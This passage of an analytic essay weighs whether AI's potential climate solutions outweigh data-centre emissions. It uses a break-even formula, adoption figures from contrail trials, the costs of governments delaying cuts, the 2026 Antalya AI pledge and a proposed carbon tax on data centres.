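Marcus made a similar objection soon after Schmidt spoke. He doubted that generative AI would do much for the climate when it couldn't reliably solve puzzles about crossing a river. That reason is out of date, since general-purpose models have now proved famous conjectures and proposed drugs that worked in laboratory tests. Such a model might well help design a better battery, so the line between useful narrow AI and wasteful general AI is less clear than it was in 2024. Joshi's evidence about the past is still sound, but it doesn't show what much stronger models will discover.

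Andrew Beebe makes the climate case for AI in Heatmap's *The Future Climate Benefits of AI Are Worth the Risks* (2026). He is an investor and may profit if others agree with him, but he acknowledges the risks. He reports that four technology companies expect to spend $745 billion on data centres in 2026, that Google's emissions in 2024 were more than 50% higher than five years earlier, and that Google is working with a developer on a gas plant of almost a gigawatt in Texas. He cites the American Airlines contrail trial as evidence of the benefits.

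The trial is a good example of AI helping the climate, but a poor argument for that gas plant, because forecasting contrails is a narrow task that probably needs only a tiny share of the computers companies are now installing. Beebe could answer that the same companies pay for both kinds of research, and that Google might never have developed the forecasts without the profits and experience from its other AI work.

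### The break-even sum

We can set out the bet as a sum. AI repays its environmental cost if:

p × a × S > E + D

Here p is the probability that AI finds the solution, a is the share of possible adoption that happens, and S is the full emissions saving if everything goes as planned. E is the emissions that AI adds, and D is any extra emissions because people put off other cuts while they wait for the solution. S, E and D are in billions of tonnes a year.

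Stern and colleagues already assume a certain level of adoption when they estimate savings, so if a is 50%, people adopt the solutions at half that level. If we leave out delay for now, AI breaks even when p × a equals E divided by S. The table shows this break-even value for different estimates.

| Data-centre emissions (billion tonnes a year) | If the full saving is 3.2 | If the full saving is 5.4 |
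|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (IEA, for 2035) | 9% | 6% |
| 0.4 (UN University, for 2030) | 13% | 7% |
| 1.6 (Stern and colleagues' highest, for 2035) | 50% | 30% |

The first two rows look very good for AI. If AI has an 80% chance of finding the solutions and people adopt them half as much as Stern and colleagues assume, the expected saving is 0.8 × 0.5 × 3.2, or about 1.3 billion tonnes. That is more than three times the emissions in either row, which include emissions from data centres' work other than AI.

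But adoption could be much lower. In the American Airlines trial, dispatchers released the new plans for 15.4% of flights, while Cathay Pacific achieved about 80% on flights it had chosen. We can't predict from contrail trials how many people will give up meat, but these two show how widely adoption can vary when the technology is similar. With p still at 80%, adoption of 15.4% would save about 0.39 billion tonnes, which is roughly break-even, and adoption of 80% would save about 2 billion.

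By comparison, making the discovery certain would raise p only from 80% to 100% and increase the saving by a quarter. Using Stern and colleagues' higher figure for the full saving would increase it by about 70%. So for solutions like theirs, adoption makes the biggest difference to the saving. p matters much more for something like cheap fusion power, which nobody has yet achieved.

Early evidence on adoption is not encouraging. Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports an IEA finding that energy companies are struggling to adopt AI tools that could cut emissions, while technology companies invest heavily in data centres.

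Schmidt's own reasoning adds to the doubt. He favours the bet because people aren't organised enough to meet their climate goals with existing solutions. If so, they may not be organised enough to use the solutions AI finds either. His bet makes most sense if AI can produce things that spread without much organisation because they are cheaper than what they replace. Solar power has spread this way. It produced about 1% of the world's electricity ten years ago and met nearly three-quarters of the growth in demand last year, according to the UN secretary-general (Guterres (2026), in *Transcript of remarks made by UN Secretary-General António Guterres*).

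The sum also leaves out any emissions AI adds by helping polluters. Joshi notes that oil and gas companies use AI to explore more efficiently and extract more fuel. If uses like this raised the world's carbon dioxide emissions by 1%, they would add about 0.4 billion tonnes a year, more than the IEA expects from all data centres in 2035. These added emissions could grow as AI gets better at serving whoever uses it.

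### What waiting costs

Suppose data centres add 0.3 billion tonnes of emissions a year for ten years before AI saves anything, a total of 3 billion tonnes. If AI then saves 1.3 billion tonnes a year while still emitting 0.3 billion, it offsets that total in three years. Such a delay is bad but manageable, unless the extra warming does irreversible harm in the meantime.

People would lose much more if the promise of AI led them to postpone other cuts. Guterres says global emissions must fall by about 6% a year, and that current national plans would deliver at best a third of that, or about 2%. Suppose governments would otherwise have cut carbon dioxide by 2% a year from the 2024 level, but wait one year before starting. Over the next ten years, the world emits an extra:

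41.6 × (1 − 0.98¹⁰) ≈ 7.6 billion tonnes

That is as much as data centres would emit in 25 years at the IEA's projected rate for 2035. Even if AI cut emissions by the full 3.2 billion tonnes a year, it would take more than two years to offset the emissions from the delay. So governments waiting for AI to cut emissions could do more damage than the electricity AI uses.

Schmidt could answer that the promise delays nothing, because governments were going to miss their goals anyway. But they can miss by a little or a lot, and emissions cuts that fall short still reduce warming. It is also hard to know whether a politician who says AI will solve the problem would have done more without that excuse.

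### The clean-power pledge

Running data centres on clean power would cut AI's emissions without giving up the research it does. If data centres used 950 terawatt-hours a year at 50 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, they would emit about 0.05 billion tonnes, and AI would need to deliver less than 2% of Stern and colleagues' lower estimate of its savings to break even. But the clean power has to be new. If a company buys electricity from an existing wind farm and the farm's former customers switch to gas, total emissions don't fall.

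The hosts of COP31, the 2026 United Nations climate conference in Turkey, launched the *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge* on 16 November. Signatories agree to support the use of AI for climate action and to take steps such as running more of their data centres on low-emission power and supporting better reporting of AI's environmental effects. The ITU (2026), the UN agency that helped organise the pledge, says there will be a progress review every year until 2030.

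At the launch, the UN climate chief Simon Stiell objected to the kind of bargain Schmidt and Huang propose. "Claims about future emissions savings cannot excuse rising pollution now," he said, as quoted by Borenstein and McDermott. He also thought it wrong to ask people to accept higher bills and more pollution today in return for promises.

Stiell's objection could hold even if AI prevents more environmental harm than it causes. Someone living beside a gas plant in Texas is exposed to the pollution now, while the benefits, if they come, will mostly go to other people later. A supporter of the bet on AI can reply that most of the people who will benefit are not yet born, and that refusing to take any risk would be unfair to them. But this justifies only the pollution that the research needs, and a company that can afford new clean power can do the research without most of that pollution.

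The pledge is too weak to make companies do this. It is voluntary, "create[s] no new obligations", and sets no targets or deadlines for using clean power. It had 80 endorsements at its launch, but only ten were from countries, according to eNCA's *UN climate chief warns of AI 'double-edged sword' at COP31* (2026). The United States, China and the European Union had not signed. Nor had Nvidia, OpenAI or Anthropic, though a business group that includes Amazon, Google and Meta had. Jill McArdle of the campaign group Beyond Fossil Fuels called the pledge a "distraction" that might make technology companies look green without requiring them to change.

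A company that pays extra for clean power while its rivals burn gas has the same problem as the country that cuts its pollution alone. A charge on carbon would reduce that disadvantage. Project Syndicate reports that the International Monetary Fund has recommended a tax specifically on data centres' emissions. The 403 American centres would have owed about $4.9 billion for the year the Harvard researchers studied if the tax had been $190 a tonne, the EPA's 2023 estimate of the damage each tonne does. That is less than 1% of what Beebe expects four companies to spend on data centres in 2026.
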